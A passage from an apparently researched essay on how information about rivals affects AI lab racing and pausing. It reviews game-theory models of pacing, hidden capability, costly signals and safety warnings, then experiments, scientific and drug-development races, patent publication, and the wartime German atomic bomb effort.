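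Faster safety research also helps. If safety advances at 80 per cent of top speed instead of 50, the two boundaries fall to 0.01 and 0.1. But a leader has to be willing to lose its advantage, because in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium it holds back while a firm that is behind races at full speed until the two are level. Firms can also wait too long to pause. With λ at 0.1, two level firms should pause if safety will catch up within about eight years. If it will take longer, each does better by racing on and accepting the risk.

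### Hidden capability

Fudenberg and Koh use a deployment lag, *L*, to represent the time a model spends inside a lab before release. In their setup, a firm's new capability becomes visible to its rival, earns money and creates danger only when the firm deploys it.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly switches to top speed. Its rival finds out only after a time *L*, when the faster models are released, and then starts racing too. By then the cheating firm is (1 − *g*)*L* ahead, and it keeps that lead until a disaster occurs because both firms are now running at top speed. A longer lag therefore gives it a larger lead. With a one-year lag and *g* = 0.5, the lead is half a year of full-speed progress, which makes the cheating firm's profits about 25 per cent higher than in a level race.

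Below the lower boundary, no lag is short enough for pacing to survive. Above the upper one, pacing survives any lag. In between, there is a longest lag that pacing can tolerate. Solving their equation with the same numbers as before gives:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | None |
| 0.03 | 3½ months |
| 0.05 | 16 months |
| 0.1 | 3 years 10 months |
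| 0.25 or more | Any |

A lag of six months would therefore ruin pacing between labs that put the yearly risk at 3 per cent, but would make no difference to labs that put it at 5 per cent. The effect of secrecy depends heavily on how dangerous the labs believe their work is, and small differences in that belief matter most near the lower boundary.

The model probably understates the temptation to cheat. In it, a lab earns nothing from a hidden AI model until launch, whereas OpenAI's Codex chief described Astra as a competitive advantage even before its release. If unreleased AI models speed up research, a lab's lead grows while it is still secret. Unreleased models can also be dangerous, in which case a breach would create risk before any rival could see it.

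Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an evaluator like METR working inside the company. The information would have to reach the rival, or at least trigger an alarm that the rival trusts. METR's exercise in early 2026 produced no public figure that one lab could use to check another's pace. (An evaluator's job also tends to get harder the longer a pause lasts.)

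In this model, shortening the lag never makes pacing harder. This is compatible with the result about waiting for proof because here each firm knows that the other is willing to keep the pace if it benefits from doing so, and is unsure only about what the other is doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, the harm from better transparency arises when a firm also doubts its rival's willingness. Neither paper combines that doubt with the freedom to pause and resume, so they don't show how much transparency would help two labs that distrust each other and could restart at any time.

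### Two firms, a known risk and a shared disaster

Trust is harder to establish among more than two labs. If danger depends on the frontier, one lab that is unwilling to stop is enough to sustain the danger. A lab that thinks each of four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of being willing to stop should put the chance that all four are willing at only 66 per cent. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players whose unsafe activity becomes fatal to everyone above an unknown threshold, and finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity are stable.

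It is less clear whether extra competitors make the others more reckless. They reduce recklessness in Polborn's model but raise the risk in the race studied by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't know when disaster will strike, but they know the hazard rate and agree on it. Real labs disagree about it, and may learn more from watching each other. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay deployment so that a rival takes the risk of experimenting first. The chance to learn from a rival's experience then gives a firm a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on trust. They also find that first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, and that this is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, as those of the leading labs are.

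In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two firms each try to deploy before the other, and the prospect of a disaster that would harm both does not restrain them. A catastrophe would harm a firm equally whichever of them caused it, so that harm does not affect its choice between deploying first and letting the rival do so. Firms therefore deploy even when they expect to lose by it, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of cases in which they do. Tan differs from Fudenberg and Koh on whether one firm's restraint changes what the other does. A shared disaster is a strong reason to stop first if stopping leads the rival to stop too, but if the rival will continue regardless, a firm does better by racing than by stopping alone, as in the worked example.

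A stop also has to reduce the danger. If existing models would stay just as dangerous forever, stopping would only prevent further increases in risk. A severe but constant danger would then give firms no reason to stop, however well they could see each other.

Finally, the firms in both papers count only their own lost profits when weighing a disaster. With α at 0.5, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* whose rival has stopped carries on unless the yearly chance of disaster is at least 39 per cent. If the firm expected its business to survive half of all disasters, the hazard rate would have to be twice as high before it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted some of the losses to society would find pacing easier to sustain. Such firms would have reason to learn whether a rival shares their concern for the public, as well as how much progress it has made.

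## Models of what an announcement or warning tells a rival

In the models so far, what each lab can see of its rival is fixed in advance, but labs also choose what to disclose. They announce breakthroughs, warn the public about dangers and promise to slow down. Unless a lab has committed to disclosure, as Fudenberg and Koh propose, it can decide case by case whether to speak, and a rival that knows this will wonder why it chose to.

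### Promises and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He may well have meant it, but a rival learns little from it about what OpenAI will do, because even a lab that has decided to continue benefits if its rival pauses and so has a reason to promise a pause.

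A costly signal is an action that shows intent because its cost would deter someone without that intent. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which Toner co-wrote at Georgetown, applies the idea to AI and distinguishes four types of cost.

| Type | When the sender pays | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
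| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost by acting as promised | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

Spending money is not enough to make a signal convincing. Suppose a lab in the earlier two-lab example could persuade its rival to pause by paying a sunk cost. A sincere lab that puts the risk of disaster at 50 per cent would raise its payoff from 30 to 60, because both labs would pause. An insincere lab that puts the risk at 10 per cent would break its word and raise its payoff from 54 to 90. The insincere lab would therefore pay up to 36 for the signal and the sincere one only up to 30, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a lab pay.

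*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds the same problem when a state tries to reassure its adversaries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from being left alone, so it will accept any sunk or installment cost that the restrained state would.

Tying hands avoids this problem if the penalty is large enough to remove the temptation to cheat. An insincere lab would then keep its word too, so the rival would no longer need to know which kind it faced. But Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation could outweigh the gains from overwhelming power, and a lab that expected to win the race might care just as little about its reputation. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state hands over and gets back only if it keeps its commitment.

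A lab's intentions can also change after a sincere signal, because different people may take charge. In August 2026 Toner welcomed a pause at OpenAI as a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article also listed four senior people who had worked on safety or ethics at the company and had recently left.

CSET examined two attempts by labs to signal restraint. Anthropic gave up revenue by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. OpenAI published a system card about the risks of GPT-4, but its release of ChatGPT four months earlier had alarmed competitors and overshadowed that message. Anthropic's delay was the more expensive signal, but a rival can interpret a delay correctly only if it knows the product was ready. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* calls the general problem "fakeability",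 meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for.

### Announcing progress

News of a breakthrough can make a rival give up or work harder, depending largely on how close the rival is. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021), an early version of a paper Kocourek later wrote with Kováč, models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how much effort to put in at every moment. More effort brings a breakthrough sooner, but each extra unit costs more than the last.

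Take a patent worth 1, a running cost of half the square of a firm's effort, and a discount rate of 0.1. If the firms can see each other's progress, Kocourek's equations give these levels of effort:

| | Rival has no breakthrough | Rival has one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm has no breakthrough** | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| **Firm has one breakthrough** | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm without one reduces its effort by 29 per cent, while a firm that already has one increases its effort by 48 per cent because the two are now level and either could win with its next success.

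Kocourek models a race in which progress is secret, but a firm can prove a breakthrough without giving away any technology. Revealing a breakthrough discourages a rival that is still behind and spurs one that is level. It also puts the firm at a disadvantage, because a rival that has succeeded, or later succeeds, will keep its own breakthrough secret. Firms reveal a breakthrough at once if the research is hard, since the rival will probably stay behind for a long time, but never reveal it if the research is easy. When the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would like the other to reveal first.

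Frontier labs look more like the easy case, since they tend to match each other's advances quickly. By this reasoning, a lab should say nothing about a breakthrough until it has a product to sell. Kocourek also finds that firms do better when they can choose whether to disclose than when disclosure is impossible or compulsory. The model doesn't include any dangers, so "better" here means only more profitable.

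A rival can also learn from an announcement that a problem is easier than it thought. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's early success always helps the other for this reason. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) finds that the effect depends on how similar the firms' research is. If their projects differ, a leader that announces a patent application can deter a follower, which might otherwise infringe the patent. If the projects are closely related, the leader's success makes the follower more hopeful about its own project, and it starts work.

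Angenendt and Ganglmair found that American companies issued more press releases about patent applications in industries where firms' products were less similar, as their model predicts. This is evidence about when firms announce, and only indirect evidence about how rivals respond. Frontier labs train similar models by similar methods, so pursuit seems the more likely response among them.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) summarises a model by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) in which announcing a milestone shows a rival that a task is feasible and that the announcer has a wider lead. Firms in that model disclose a milestone when the news deters the rival more than encourages it. Ding's own model is about a lab that may issue a safety warning even though it expects its rival to speed up.

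### A warning that hints at progress

In Ding's model, lab A tests a system and finds evidence of a dangerous capability. Outsiders can verify the evidence, and if A publishes it, defenders can act on it, for instance by patching vulnerable software. Lab B then decides whether to keep to its schedule or speed up. The warning proves that the danger is real without describing A's research progress. But advanced projects produce such findings more often, so B can infer that A's project is more likely to be advanced. Speeding up because of this inference is called pursuit.

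The model uses these quantities:

- *q* is the probability that a lab with a dangerous finding is advanced, meaning that it has a lead its rival could still overcome. Here it is 0.6.
- *u* is how probable it must be that A is advanced before B gains by speeding up. Here it is 0.4.
- *b* is what A gains from a warning, through fewer accidents and any outside reward.
- *K*_H is what pursuit costs A if A is advanced, and *K*_L is what it costs A if not. Here they are 2 and 1.
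- *C* is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning, here 5. Each lab's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*.
- *x* is the probability that B speeds up after a warning.

The value of *u* depends on B's payoffs. For example, catching up might be worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't, while speeding up lowers B's payoff by 2 and the proven danger lowers it by another 2. B gains by speeding up only if the probability that A is advanced is above 4/10. The confirmed danger discourages B from speeding up, but the hint of progress encourages it. If *q* were below *u*, the hint would be too weak to change B's decision.

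Lab A warns if its cost of preparing the warning is less than *b* − *Kx*, with *K* being *K*_H or *K*_L. The share of labs that warn is therefore (*b* − *Kx*)/*C*. Advanced labs lose more from pursuit, so they stay silent more often. Ding shows that B speeds up with probability *x* = *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where

*b*† = *K*_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*_H − *K*_L)/(*q* − *u*) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8.

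If *b* is 1.4, B speeds up after half of all warnings. Of the labs with a dangerous finding, 8 per cent of the advanced ones warn and 18 per cent of the others do. Since 60 per cent of these labs are advanced, the probability that a warning comes from an advanced lab is

(0.6 × 0.08)/(0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.4.

Suppose a government rewards labs for reporting and *b* rises to 2.1. If B still pursued only half of warnings, 22 per cent of advanced labs would warn and 32 per cent of the others would. B would put the probability that a warning came from an advanced lab at 51 per cent and would gain by pursuing every warning. But if it did that, only 2 per cent of advanced labs would warn, against 22 per cent of the others, and the probability would fall to 12 per cent. B would then have no reason to pursue any. The two sides' choices are in equilibrium only if B pursues three quarters of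 warnings, which brings the probability back to exactly 40 per cent.

B's belief stays at 0.4 because that is the only value at which B is willing to pursue some warnings and ignore others. At any other value, B would pursue all of them or none, which would change the mix of labs willing to warn.

The higher reward produces 50% more warnings, but 2.25 times as many warnings that provoke pursuit. Someone who checked only that the warnings were accurate and came from the same mix of labs would miss the change. Ding also tries a version in which rivals have different costs of speeding up. In that version, the belief rises slightly with the reward, but less than it would if rivals didn't respond.

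When *b* is no higher than *K*_L, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody warns, because B would treat any warning as proof that the sender was advanced. Ding thinks this equilibrium is unlikely to last, because less advanced labs lose less from being pursued and so have more reason to start warning.

### When a warning makes an accident less likely

A warning lowers the risk of an accident if the defenders' response removes more danger than pursuit adds. In Ding's numerical example, the response lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4, so warnings reduce the risk as long as B pursues fewer than three quarters of them. An accident would lower A's payoff by 25, so the defenders' response is worth 25 × 0.03 = 0.75 to A. Any benefit above 0.75 has to come from an outside reward.

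With those risks and the earlier values for everything else, the model gives these results. The last column averages over all tests that find the danger, whether or not the lab publishes.

| Benefit of warning (*b*) | Pursuit after a warning | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 27% | 4% | 10% | −0.12 |
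| 1.05 | 38% | 6% | 14% | −0.14 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 8% | 18% | −0.12 |
| 2.1 | 75% | 12% | 27% | 0 |
| 2.8 | 100% | 16% | 36% | +0.24 |

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if labs gain nothing from them except a safer world. A lab in that position spends resources preparing the warning, may lose part of its lead and suffers from any accident that pursuit causes, so it warns only if it expects the defenders' response to remove more risk than pursuit adds. An outside reward, such as publicity or legal protection for labs that report, weakens this guarantee because the lab may then warn even if doing so increases the danger.

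A small reward helps in this example because A doesn't count the harm an accident would do to others, and so warns too rarely. The best value of *b* is 1.05, which requires a reward of 0.3 and is only slightly better than the result with no reward. If A's own losses from an accident were large enough, any reward would increase the risk.

Compulsory publication would be worse here than any of the rewards in the table. B would know that 60 per cent of the findings came from advanced labs and would pursue every one, so each finding would add a full percentage point to the risk.

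A confidential channel that reaches defenders but not B works much better. Suppose it reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3. A public warning is still worth 1.4 to A, while a confidential report is worth 1.15. An advanced lab gains 0.25 by going public but loses 2 if B pursues, so it will go public only if the chance of pursuit is no more than one in eight. If B pursued more often, all the advanced labs would report confidentially and B would be pursuing labs with no lead. Pursuit therefore falls from half of public warnings to an eighth, and B's belief stays at 0.4.

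In this case 23 per cent of advanced labs report, up from 8 per cent, and about half of them do so confidentially. The average reduction in accident risk grows from 0.12 to 0.57 percentage points. If public and confidential reports earn the same reward, raising it doesn't increase pursuit, because the extra benefit of going public stays the same. These results assume that confidential reports never reach the rival. Some confidential reporting channels already exist.

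### What the model leaves out

Ding assumes that a warning gives no direct information about A's progress, but real warnings often include capability scores. For example, when Anthropic warned about its Mythos model in April 2026, it published benchmark results and a system card that was 244 pages long, according to DGI's *The Deferral Trap* (University of Maryland).

Suppose that, in the worked example, every warning revealed exactly how advanced the sender was. B would then pursue every warning from an advanced lab and none from the others. No advanced lab would warn, because the loss of 2 from certain pursuit would exceed the benefit of 1.4, while the share of other labs that warned would rise from 18 to 28 per cent. The accident risk would fall by 0.34 percentage points instead of 0.12, though nobody would hear about the dangers that advanced labs had found. In practice, a lab would struggle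 to prove that it was not advanced, because outsiders can't measure its internal gap.

An advanced lab that publishes scores with its warning must therefore expect either a large benefit from doing so or only a small loss from rivals' pursuit. The loss might be small because rivals are already working as fast as they can, or the lab might think its lead is too large for anyone to close. Ding's model assumes that no lead is that large, and Ding notes that news of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival instead.

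The model also has only one rival, which makes a single decision and sends no warnings of its own. Lab A can withhold evidence but can't fake it, so false alarms about the danger never arise. The guarantee about voluntary warnings could fail if a warning protected A's own customers while pursuit endangered other people, because A might then warn even though the total risk went up. A rule that forced labs to publish dangerous findings could also lead them to run fewer tests.

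Ding doesn't measure how often real warnings provoke pursuit, and says public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. To find out, a researcher would need to know the rival's earlier plans, as with clustered launches. The researcher would also have to separate faster work on capabilities from steps that only help defenders, because those steps can look like a competitive response but add none of the danger.

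## Experiments, and measured effects in other research races

Public records can't show what a lab would have done if it had never heard about its rival. Experiments can test how such knowledge affects behavior by varying what each player learns. But experiments on technology races have mostly varied the rewards, the risks or the players' positions, and gave all players full information. The best evidence about what people do when they learn of a rival comes from studies of biologists, drug companies and inventors.

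### A race between pairs of strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. If both players chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had taken the most steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

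Only winners risked losing their earnings for making unsafe moves. A winner whose moves were all unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The risk was proportional to the share of moves that were unsafe, so a winner in the 60 per cent group who chose unsafe moves half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

These rules strongly reward a small lead. If both players play safe throughout a nine-round race, they tie and each earns 59 points. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and earns 110.4 points. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, the chance of losing those points is one in ten, so the player earns about 99 points on average. In the terms of the one-shot models, the race is as decisive as it can be.

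Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that those with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56 per cent of moves were unsafe at each level of risk.

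The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first participants behaved, and 64 per cent of its moves were unsafe. This difference is only just statistically significant, and not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also differed in where participants came from, with 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

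Fernández Domingos and Han's better-known results come from an exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns they had not predicted. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of choosing unsafe by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. But in the kind of regression they had registered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs that were reckless from the start.

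The evidence about falling behind is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest version of the analysis gives the effect of being one step further ahead, which depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of choosing unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −7% |
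| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

Only the top row has its own significance test, and the result is significant only when the analysis also accounts for each player's opening move. Leaders who had just played safe tended to keep playing safe, while those who had just played unsafe were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again.

The copying result is partly encouraging because players copied restraint too. They were more likely to play safe if their rival had just done so, as in the models where one firm's visible stop leads the other to stop. But players always saw their rival's last move, earnings, risk and position accurately and immediately. Because the quality of this information never varied, the experiment can't show whether worse information would have made players more or less reckless. The danger also threatened only the player who took the risk, whereas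 an AI disaster could harm everyone.

### Patent races and tournaments

Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players spend money to advance and the first to finish wins. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a theory by Harris and Vickers about how the gap between competitors affects how much they invest. Most of its predictions about the gap failed. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more as they neared the end, but so did players in general.

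A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired players randomly and anonymously, gave them complete information, and varied their starting positions and distance from the target. It found a clearer pattern, with tied players making the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. Kocourek's equations give the same order once a firm has made its first breakthrough.

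The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether followers try less hard than leaders. The later one supports the idea that competitors push hardest when they know they are level. Neither experiment compared players who could see the gap with players who couldn't. Investing also carried no danger in either experiment, so the results don't show whether a lab that works harder because it is level with a rival would also take fewer precautions.

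According to Fernández Domingos and Han's summary of other economists' research on tournaments, people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes more of the prize. This fits the behaviour of the trailing team in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. But to measure how learning the ranking affects competitors, an experimenter has to show it to some and hide it from others.

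### Games in which players can keep secrets

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about an AI race, teams can keep their actions and research secret and try to uncover each other's secrets by hacking or spying. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then works out the results.

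When all research was public, the companies "almost always" ended up racing. When research was secret, winning often depended on hacking a rival or keeping its hackers out. Deception was common, even after teams had signed agreements. In one example, the team playing Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research was complete, then secretly advanced it anyway. Hidden cheating of this kind is the danger described in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several game years and then agreed on treaties with strict verification.

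This doesn't show that openness causes racing, because teams chose when to be secret and nobody compared matched games with and without secrecy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so some of the racing came from the rules. Their findings rest on three facilitators' recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The games are more useful for showing what people try when they have the chance. At least 39 of them included players who worked in, or were training for, AI development or governance, and those players readily spied and broke promises.

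### Biologists who think they have a rival

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams can't see how far their rivals have got. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured both speed and quality using a public database that records when teams collected their data and how well each published shape fits those data.

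Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each protein was likely to attract, using facts known before the work began. Proteins near the top of this scale were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Teams finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Important proteins might be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as importance rose, which suggests that competition explains at least part of the decline.

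Hill and Stein then ran a survey experiment that comes closer than any of the race games to varying what competitors believe about each other. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10 per cent, and told the rest that it was above 90 per cent.

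| | Rival unlikely | Rival likely |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish and submit | 17 months | 11 months |
| Index of planned quality checks | Baseline | 3.4% lower |

They repeated the survey with 8,237 researchers across ten fields. Believing they had a rival led researchers in every field to plan less time for the work, and in nearly all fields to plan fewer checks.

The biologists planned to save about a third of the time but drop very few checks, so most of the time saved must have come from other changes, such as putting other projects aside. Racing doesn't necessarily mean cutting precautions in proportion to the time saved. But people may be reluctant to admit in a survey that they would cut corners, and the quality of the real structures fell considerably.

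The survey also suggests that scientists assume they have rivals when they have no information. Structural biologists put the chance of a similar project elsewhere at 57 per cent for an ordinary project and 72 per cent for one likely to reach a top journal. In the database, the 4-point difference was a 60 per cent increase, which implies that only around 7 to 11 per cent of structures were in a race. The two measures are not equivalent, because the database counts only teams working on an identical structure at the same time, while the survey asked about "a very similar project". Even so, the gap between the two measures is large enough to suggest that many researchers hurry because they wrongly believe they have rivals, and that they could slow down if they had reliable information that they had none.

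*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost such a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. If biologists rush even when second place is worth this much, AI labs that expect the winner to take far more of the reward would presumably rush at least as hard.

The comparison with frontier AI labs is weaker in other ways. A lab knows who its rivals are but is uncertain about their progress and plans, which the survey didn't vary. Biologists can also repair rushed work, but a lab may not get a second attempt after a serious accident. In biology, later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, though the average wait for a better structure was 3.1 years.

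### Drug companies that hear of a rival's failure

News about a rival can also lead a company to drop a project. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. He measured how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a competitor dropped one.

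| Competitor's abandoned project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

Companies dropped an average of 1.2 per cent of projects per quarter, and the closest kind of competitor failure raised that rate to roughly 2.5 per cent. Krieger found no rise in the three quarters before the news of a failure, which makes it less likely that a shared problem ended both projects independently. Some companies also openly cited a competitor's failure as their reason. NewLink Genetics did so when it stopped a trial of a drug similar to Incyte's cancer drug, which had failed in 2018.

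Companies reacted mainly to what a competitor's failure implied about their own chances, even though the failure also left them more of the market. Frontier labs are similar enough to belong in the top row of the table. If one of them showed convincingly that a method doesn't work, or that it would harm the company using it, the others would have a selfish reason to abandon it. Unlike the safety warnings in Ding's model, a failed trial doesn't suggest that the company reporting it is ahead.

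Two of Krieger's other results are less encouraging. When few companies were competing to treat a disease, the failure of a drug with a different mechanism made the others *less* likely to quit, presumably because they now had a better chance of a large market. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so one lab's exit might encourage the rest in the same way. Companies also did not react to phase II failures when their own projects had already reached phase III, so a lab close to launching a product may pay little attention to trouble at a competitor further behind.

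Drug companies also know far more about their rivals' projects than AI labs do. They usually announce the end of a trial promptly, and outsiders can tell which projects share a mechanism. AI labs have no comparable duty to report the training runs and methods they abandon. The decisions Krieger studied are also very different from a lab pausing all its most advanced work, because a company that drops a single drug project can move the money to another.

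### Inventors who learn of each other sooner

A change in American patent law shortened the detection lag across the economy. Before the change, a patent application stayed secret until the patent office granted it, which took about three and a half years on average. The office published most applications filed from 29 November 2000 onward 18 months after filing. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) estimated that applications became public about two years earlier on average, and the 2023 version revised this to about a year and a half.

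The study compared 316,563 American patent applications with European applications for the same inventions, which the European office had always published after 18 months. After the United States adopted the same practice, later patents cited the American ones 14.7 per cent more often, and the first citations arrived sooner. Nearly identical patents became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were repeating less of each other's work.

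Earlier publication didn't lead companies to do less research. Companies in fields with the longest previous delays, which gained the most from the change, increased their research spending. About 16 more months of earlier disclosure went with a 4 per cent rise. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* adds that biomedical companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the change, so learning about each other also helped them make deals.

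For frontier labs, the results suggest that hearing about rivals' research sooner could reduce duplicated work and still speed up the field. But a patent reveals both that an invention exists and how it works, so Hegde and colleagues can't separate the effect of knowing a rival's position from the effect of learning its methods. A report that gave only a lab's level of capability would teach competitors much less. Patents also give inventors legal protection in return for disclosure, and most of what a lab knows about training models lacks that protection. The study measured innovation, not safety, so it doesn't show whether the extra research was more or less careful.

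### What an experiment on information quality would have to vary

Fernández Domingos and Han's race would be a good starting point if the rules were changed so that both players lost their earnings in a disaster and players could choose to stop. The experimenter could then randomly assign pairs to receive different kinds of information.

| What to vary | Possible conditions | What it would test |
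|---|---|---|
| Delay | Players see the rival's moves at once, three rounds late or never | Whether a shorter detection lag makes stopping more common |
| Accuracy | Reports are right 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time | How much harm false alarms do, and when poor intelligence is useless |
| Content | Players see the rival's position, its safety choices or both | Whether news of progress encourages racing while news of restraint encourages restraint |
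| Common knowledge | Players know, or don't know, that the rival receives the same reports | Whether restraint lasts only if both sides know it is visible |
| Trust | A known share of rivals are computer players that never stop | Whether faster news helps players who doubt each other |

The experimenter would have to vary both the delay in news and the players' trust in each other, because Fudenberg and Koh predict that faster news can make stopping harder for players who doubt each other. They would also need to vary the size of the risk, so that some pairs faced a prisoner's dilemma and others an assurance game.

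All this would take many more people than the roughly 100 to 140 that Fernández Domingos and Han had at each level of risk. Reliably detecting a small effect, a fifth of a standard deviation, takes about 400 people in each condition, and more if paired players influence each other. Combining three delays with two levels of trust would therefore take at least 2,400 people. Recruiting that many online is feasible, but they would be strangers playing for a few pounds. Employees of AI companies have taken part in four of the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, so a smaller version with people closer to the real decisions may also be possible.

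## What arms-race history shows about good and bad intelligence

Governments in twentieth-century arms races had far more at stake than the players in any experiment, and their archives now show much of what they believed about each other. Three cases are especially useful because historians know what a government believed, what was true, when it learned the truth and what it did next.

### The German atomic bomb

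In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier. This fear became the main reason many refugee scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb first.

Early in 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The US Army took charge of the American effort that summer. German physicists continued a small project to build a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction.

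The Allies took more than two and a half years to learn this for certain. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and read papers that German physicists had left there, which described early experiments and nothing close to a weapon. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted more proof. Alsos provided it in spring 1945 by capturing Germany's uranium and its leading nuclear scientists.

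The Manhattan Project didn't slow down. More than 120,000 people were working on it in mid-1944, and its huge factories were starting to produce bomb material. The well-known exception among the scientists was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after hearing that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others because they feared for their careers.

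Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein as later saying that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". They suggest that uncertainty about Germany helps explain why the United States put speed ahead of safety, despite Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That may be true of the early years, but the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes in the war with Japan and, for some officials, in the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union.

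### How the United States imagined a missile gap

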